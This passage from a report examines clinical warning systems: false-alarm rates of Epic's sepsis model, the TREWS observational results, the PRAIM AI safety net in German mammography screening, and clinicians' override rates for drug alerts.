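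The rate of false alarms also depends on whether one counts visits or individual alerts. The figures in the table treat each visit as one case, with a single alert the first time the score crosses the threshold. But the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse may want to know whether *this* alert means that sepsis is coming soon. When each alert was counted separately, only 2% to 4% preceded sepsis within four hours, and staff would have had to handle 24 to 69 alerts for each true one. Over the whole hospital stay, the number was 4 to 8. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar contrast for the same version elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalization but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

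Hospitals can silence repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

Some patients had no blood count in their first hour, so the software could not produce a usable score before they met the sepsis criteria. The researchers left out these patients, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital that relies on the alerts would get no warning for them.

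#### Do staff respond, and does it help?

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. That is close to the share of true alerts in the 2021 study, but nothing shows that the alerts staff acknowledged were the true ones. Staff may also have read some alerts without clicking to acknowledge them.

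The results for another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), look more encouraging. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed it with advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors, and it prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it in five hospitals. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), their analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis, and mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients.

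This result shows that patients did better when clinicians responded quickly, but not that the alert was the reason. Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. They may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients who would have done better anyway, because their sepsis was easy to recognise and treat or their ward had enough staff. The comparison also doesn't include patients treated without TREWS, so it can't show how many deaths the system prevented.

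A randomised trial in Thailand avoids some of these problems. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review of 11 studies, 68% of sepsis patients in the trial's machine-learning alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. So an alert can speed up treatment. Only three of the 11 studies measured what happened after an alert system went into use. The other eight measured only how well the model predicted sepsis.

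### Mammography in Germany

In the German breast-screening program, two radiologists read each set of X-rays independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists in the study could use software in which an AI gave its opinion only when it was confident. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

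The AI tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before reading them. It classed 1.5% as highly suspicious, but radiologists could not see this at first. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, a warning called the *safety net* appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change their assessment or keep it. The AI gave no result for the remaining 39% or so.

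The safety net thus warns of a possible *human* error, with the AI's opinion as the evidence. It also avoids repeating what the radiologist already thinks, which was the main weakness of the first Epic model. The counts for the 260,739 women in the AI group are:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI classed the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Warning appeared, because the radiologist had judged it normal | 2,233 |
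| Radiologist changed their assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

A warning appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, and radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings. At least 9% of the warnings were correct, close to the 12% for the first Epic model. The share could be higher, because nobody yet knows how many women had cancer after radiologists rejected their warnings. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this after two to three years.

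Radiologists may have accepted so many of these warnings, even though most led to no cancer diagnosis, because the warnings were rare and each marked a spot on an image that they could recheck immediately. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations in the safety-net category and 30 seconds for those without an AI opinion. As in the chemical-plant experiments, people seem willing to check alarms that are mostly false if checking is quick. But the radiologists were also specialists whose main task at that moment was to find cancer, so the quick check may not be the only reason.

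Recalls that followed an accepted warning found cancer in 38% of cases, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them (1%) had cancer. The normal tag was therefore a good guide, though this count leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Radiologists read examinations with a normal tag in a median of 16 seconds, and the researchers acknowledge that the tag may make them less likely to find something suspicious.

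The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues write would otherwise have been missed. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive, so finding it can lead to unnecessary treatment. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) instead added an AI to the usual two readers to flag cases for further review. They also found additional cancers, and their design makes it easier to see what the AI adds to double reading.

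#### How much did the AI improve screening?

Overall, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment made a large difference. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it mainly for those tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which were more likely to show cancer. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had clearly more recalls, 44.5 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted by giving more weight to the kinds of examinations that radiologists read about equally often with and without AI. Several other adjustment methods gave similar results, but none can replace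 random assignment.

The size of the increase fits the safety-net counts, since 204 cancers among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000. But the comparison measures the combined effect of normal tags, warnings and new software. It doesn't show what would happen if the warning used a different threshold, or if radiologists saw the AI's opinion first.

### Drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors and pharmacists when a new drug could interact with another the patient takes, or when the patient's record lists an allergy to it. These alerts usually come from databases of known risks rather than from a confidence score, and they flag a possible problem with a decision a person has made. They are useful evidence for this report because people see so many of them.

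*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) reports that health professionals override up to 90% of drug interaction alerts, for reasons that include low clinical relevance and poor visual design. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and they overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often (98.5%).

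An override can be the right decision, and a person who overrides an alert may still have paid attention to it. Override rates like these are therefore not always a sign of *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because there are too many alerts, though researchers often interpret them that way. In 58% of the allergy overrides, the stated reason included a promise to take precautions. If clinicians kept that promise, the alert did some good even though they prescribed the drug. But they may have clicked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and the counts don't show which they did.

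An override rate of 90% could mean that nine in ten alerts are useless and people correctly reject them, or that people dismiss alerts whether or not they are useful. Only a review of the individual cases can show whether the overrides were justified. The 2025 review describes a large medical center where each admission triggered an average of 48 alerts. Of these, 92% were later judged clinically insignificant, so overriding most of them would have been right. The center then redesigned the system, which reduced the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted it better. This account is second-hand and doesn't include how often people overrode the 8% of alerts that mattered.

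*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes make them break down some painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) between 2020 and 2024. Of these overrides, 845 concerned patients who had taken a painkiller of this type before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients and 4% for the others. They may have reasoned that someone who had tolerated the drug could take it again, so the overrides look more like decisions based on extra knowledge than like fatigue. The override counts don't include what happened to the patients, so they can't be used to judge whether those decisions were safe.

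Responses to graded alerts differ greatly by level. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital's software stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a "mandatory" alert, 54% of those with a "warning" and 1% of those with a "reminder". The 52,146 reminders made up 42% of all alerts but stopped only 517 prescriptions. This resembles the laboratory finding that people ignore the lowest stage of a graded alarm. But the levels also differed in how serious the problem was and probably in how hard the alert was to override, so the figures don't show that people responded to the labels themselves.

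### What changes after a warning goes into use

Hospitals can learn from records of daily use how many warnings staff receive, how many they act on, how long each check takes and when a threshold stops working. An experiment of an hour or two can't show this. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), for example, researchers tested a Google AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect decisions, and had to reset its threshold because the new cases differed from the old ones.

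Warnings can also change the records that researchers use to grade them. The 2026 study of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs but no infection, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the false alarm is scored as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this problem and found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the old version had also triggered alerts, so both periods could contain the same distortion.

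Which property of a signal affected the results is harder to identify from daily use. TREWS and the first Epic model differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they had from staff, so we can't attribute the better results with TREWS to its discrimination or any other single metric.

The change from the first to the second Epic model was closer to an experiment, because the four health systems kept their procedures and replaced only the model that triggered the alerts. But several properties of the alerts changed at once, including the AUROC and the share of true alerts. The researchers also compared only the two models' predictions, so they can't say whether clinicians responded to more of the new alerts or whether fewer patients died.
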